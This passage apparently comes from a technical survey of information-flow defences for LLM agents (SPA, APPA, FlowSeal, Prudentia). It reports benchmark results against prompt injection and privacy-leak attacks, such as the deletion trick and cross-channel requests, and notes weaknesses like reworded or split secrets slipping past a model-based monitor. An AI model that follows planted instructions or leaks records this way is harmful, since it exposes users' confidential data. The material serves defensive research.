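| AgentDojo-MQ, successful attacks | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Planning first seems to have stopped nearly all of these attacks. On the original benchmark, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without label checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but nearly halved the number of completed tasks, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted data to an important tool. The planted texts were mainly meant to change the agent's plan, but the checks also protect against an attacker who leaves the plan unchanged and supplies a false account number. On AgentDojo-MQ, two of the successes recorded with the checks on were not real, because SPA had rejected the plan.

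When a request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Counting results that the agent never stored as failures lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. The mode that hides tool descriptions completed at most 14.1% of tasks on either benchmark, because about three-quarters of its runs failed to match the plan to real tools.

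For Ana's repair, SPA would need a branch for every likely fault before it had read the log. SPA also makes no exception for short answers, so if the choice of branch depended on the issue, every step in that branch would count as untrusted and the checker would reject a push. Ana could instead ask what the log shows, read the answer, and then write a new request that names the file to repair. But she would then be choosing what to read next, which she wanted the agent to do.

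### APPA: checking again after each read

APPA, the system that looks for another permitted route when a check blocks the agent, lets the agent plan as it goes. Before each tool call, it works out what label the context would have afterwards. For a tool $f$ whose result is expected to have the label $d_f$, it checks the call against

$$\ell(c_t) \sqcup d_f.$$

Checking only the context's label before a call isn't enough when a tool reads and sends data in the same call. One tool used in testing reads a confidential financial record and emails it to an outside lawyer. A harness that checked only the label would allow this call, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. When the tool returns, APPA checks the result before adding it to the context, in case it's unexpected.

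APPA also needs no strict or permissive default for unlabelled files. It gives the context a partial label $(\ell, U)$, where $\ell$ combines the known labels and $U$ lists the sources whose labels are unknown. Ana's agent could read an unlabelled log and keep working. If it later tried to push, APPA would run an approved program to determine the log's label, and would block the push if no such program existed. The program can't assign a label more permissive than a limit set in advance, but it can assign the wrong label within that limit.

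When a check blocks a call, APPA reports which of these routes the policy permits:

- The agent can complete a missing step, such as recording legal clearance before it emails a contract.
- A person or another approved authority can allow that exact call once.
- Approved software can remove confidential details from the data, or determine a missing label.
- The agent can do a restrictive read in a child branch, which is a temporary copy of its conversation.

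If the only obstacle is that a read would restrict the context, the agent can also accept the restriction and continue.

A child branch starts with its parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had read customers.csv could open a branch, copy the names into it and post them from there. To keep permission to post public comments from the main context, the agent therefore has to read customers.csv in a separate branch from the start. Opening a branch after the file is in the main context won't restore that permission.

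A branch can return an answer in a form that its parent fixed beforehand, such as one of four fault types. The answer may still be false, so APPA lets whoever deploys the system decide whether the parent should treat it as trusted. Discarding a branch doesn't undo a comment it has posted, so all branches share a record of completed actions.

APPA's guarantees rely on accurate tool descriptions and on the programs that check calls, clean data and assign labels, not on the model. *APPA* reports tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using both ordinary instructions and instructions that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow commands found in data.

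APPA was tested on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks. No attack succeeded in 720 runs, and APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks, depending on the model and instructions. With a permissive policy, the agents completed about 83% to 96% of the tasks, but attacks succeeded in up to 69% of runs. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, no attack succeeded against APPA in 600 runs. APPA completed 87% to 91% of these tasks, close to the 88% to 93% for an open version that didn't stop attacks.

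The result on Bench-Corp is weaker evidence because the researchers designed the tasks to exercise APPA's own features, but comparing versions of APPA is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88.0% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without child branches, and 35.0% without the recovery plans. No attacks succeeded in any of these versions, so the branches and recovery plans helped the agent finish its work but weren't needed for security.

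Two configurations of FIDES did much worse on Bench-Corp, completing 36% to 46% of tasks while attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs. The researchers set up both configurations themselves, and the policies lacked several rules the tasks required, such as sending a message only once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FIDES is less secure with suitable policies. The 1,320 runs without a successful attack also repeat only 44 task designs, so they cover less variety than 1,320 different tasks would.

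In a separate test, APPA blocked all 30 unauthorised message deliveries but completed only 24 of 30 authorised ones. In the other six, the agent used the wrong tool for the reply or changed wording that the task required.

### FlowSeal: checking what leaves

The context's label blocks a public comment after Ana's agent has read customers.csv, even if the comment says only "We are looking into this". FlowSeal avoids this by comparing the text of each outgoing message with the protected records:

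1. Before the agent starts, someone registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. Software can do some of this from existing access lists.
2. The agent can list the records without seeing their contents, and can ask an owner for permission to share one.
3. When the agent reads something, software outside the model scans the result for protected records and updates a tracker. Anything the agent derives from several records needs permission for all of them.
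4. When the agent tries to write or share something, the same software identifies the destination. It allows destinations on a trusted list and blocks those on a forbidden list.
5. For any other destination, a separate language model receives the relevant records and the proposed text. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".

The tracker marks every registered record as tainted from the start, so the order in which the agent reads them has little effect on what it may send. The agent can still make harmless comments, but the decision to release text depends on a language model's judgement.

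Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal to defend against people who trick an agent through ordinary requests. One of their attacks gives the agent a shared page that mixes true and false facts about someone, then asks it to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves reveal which facts are true. For example, an outsider could post 20 company names and ask Ana's agent to remove those that aren't customers.

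The attacks were tested on 105 scenarios, three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The defence in the comparison was a detailed set of instructions to verify identities and get consent.

| Attack | Items leaked with consent instructions | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Present the disclosure as work on a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask the agent to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
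| Send the request through one channel and collect the answer in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The instructions failed because the agent applied them only if it first recognised that a request was for private information. FlowSeal runs its check on every outgoing call, whether or not the agent has recognised the problem. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the items under another model-based defence and none under FlowSeal.

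Shim and colleagues then removed or changed one part of FlowSeal at a time. The table shows the leak rate for the shared-document attack and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No software check on outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
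| Separate model always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Separate model always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The system depends on the separate model. If that model always gives the same answer, the system either leaks a quarter of the items or becomes useless. The model's main weakness is that it can miss a secret the agent has reworded. It also sometimes blocks a harmless message that only mentions a record's name. An attacker might split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

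FlowSeal also often fails to share information when it should. When the owner was willing to consent, it completed only 32.7% of the authorised disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences tested. It asked for consent less often, so the owner had fewer chances to give it.

Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model and assume that the tools work correctly. They also claim that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but the harness performs the label checks. A label restricting the context to Ana and Ben would stop the edit to the outsider's list, because the edit sends information to people who are not allowed to read customers.csv. FlowSeal's advantage is that it can still allow an unrelated edit.

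FlowSeal can only protect records that someone has registered in advance, which is a serious limitation for an agent that finds its own files. If Ana's agent found an old copy of the customer list that nobody knew about, the separate model might have no record to compare with the outgoing text.

### When to ask a person

A harness could ask Ana before every important action, or only when an action would override a label. Kolluri and colleagues measure how many questions the second approach saves. Let $n$ be the number of tasks, $D$ the set of tasks that the agent completes, and $v_i$ the number of calls in task $i$ that need approval. Their two measures are

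$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \in D} v_i, \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in D : v_i \le k\}|}{n}.$$

The load is the total number of approvals in completed tasks. TCR@$k$ is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each, so TCR@0 measures how much it can do without any approvals.

The simplest comparison runs one basic agent, using o3-mini (an OpenAI model from 2025), under two approval rules. On AgentDojo, the agent needed 48.2 approvals when it had to ask before every consequential call. When it asked only about calls that broke the label policy, it needed 32.4, about a third fewer, and completed the same share of tasks.

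Hiding untrusted text reduced the number of approvals further, to 18.8 for FIDES. Prudentia, whose planner also knows the policies, needed 2.9 times fewer approvals than the basic agent, a small improvement on FIDES. Its advantage was larger with o4-mini (19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES), though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals users must give in two ways. It avoids inspecting hidden text unless the task requires it, which raised the share of tasks completed without approvals by up to 25% among tasks whose steps don't depend on the data. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 2.5 on tasks that do depend on the data.

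The published loads leave out tasks that the agent failed. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failures the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy, and they expect that a user would soon stop it. The user would still receive some requests about those calls before then, so the loads probably understate the number of interruptions.

When an agent asks fewer questions, each one matters more. If Ana endorses the outsider's issue, her agent can act on everything in it without asking again, whereas approving only the push lets her look at the code change itself. Endorsement makes sense for a short list of tasks from a colleague, but for a stranger's bug report Ana would be safer approving the push. Kolluri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to confidential data. Prudentia can't ask for blanket permission to release a file, because whether a release is appropriate depends on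 the recipient and the situation.

An agent may still need to ask the user before acting, even when the label checks permit the action. Ana, for example, would want her agent to ask before deleting the production database.

### Starting with a fresh context

An agent whose labels block its next step could restart with an empty context. But if the first agent saved an unlabelled note based on the outsider's issue and the new agent opens it, the harness may treat the outsider's advice as trusted, as it would with text copied into a private repository.

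The label of a fresh context has to include everything that the new agent receives. If $q$ is the user's request and $X$ is the set of notes, summaries, saved results and other data that the harness carries over, the starting label should be

$$\ell(c'_0) = \ell(q) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in X} \ell(x).$$

If the first agent drafts the new request, the request needs a label that reflects what that agent had read.

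SPA follows this rule across requests. In its example, an agent stores an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA restores the untrusted label when the new plan retrieves the invoice, so a policy that requires trusted payment details will block the payment. The new planner also never reads the invoice's text, so instructions in the invoice can't change the plan.

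A new agent that receives a full summary with its labels has no more freedom than the old one had. A fresh context helps when it can omit the restricted material. Ana could have one agent read the issue and post a comment, and another read customers.csv and push the repair. Together, they could complete both tasks, which no reading order allowed in a single context, as long as neither received anything from the other. If they shared a folder, its files would need labels too. Otherwise, the first agent could edit a deployment script after reading the issue, and the second could push that edit to production as trusted code.
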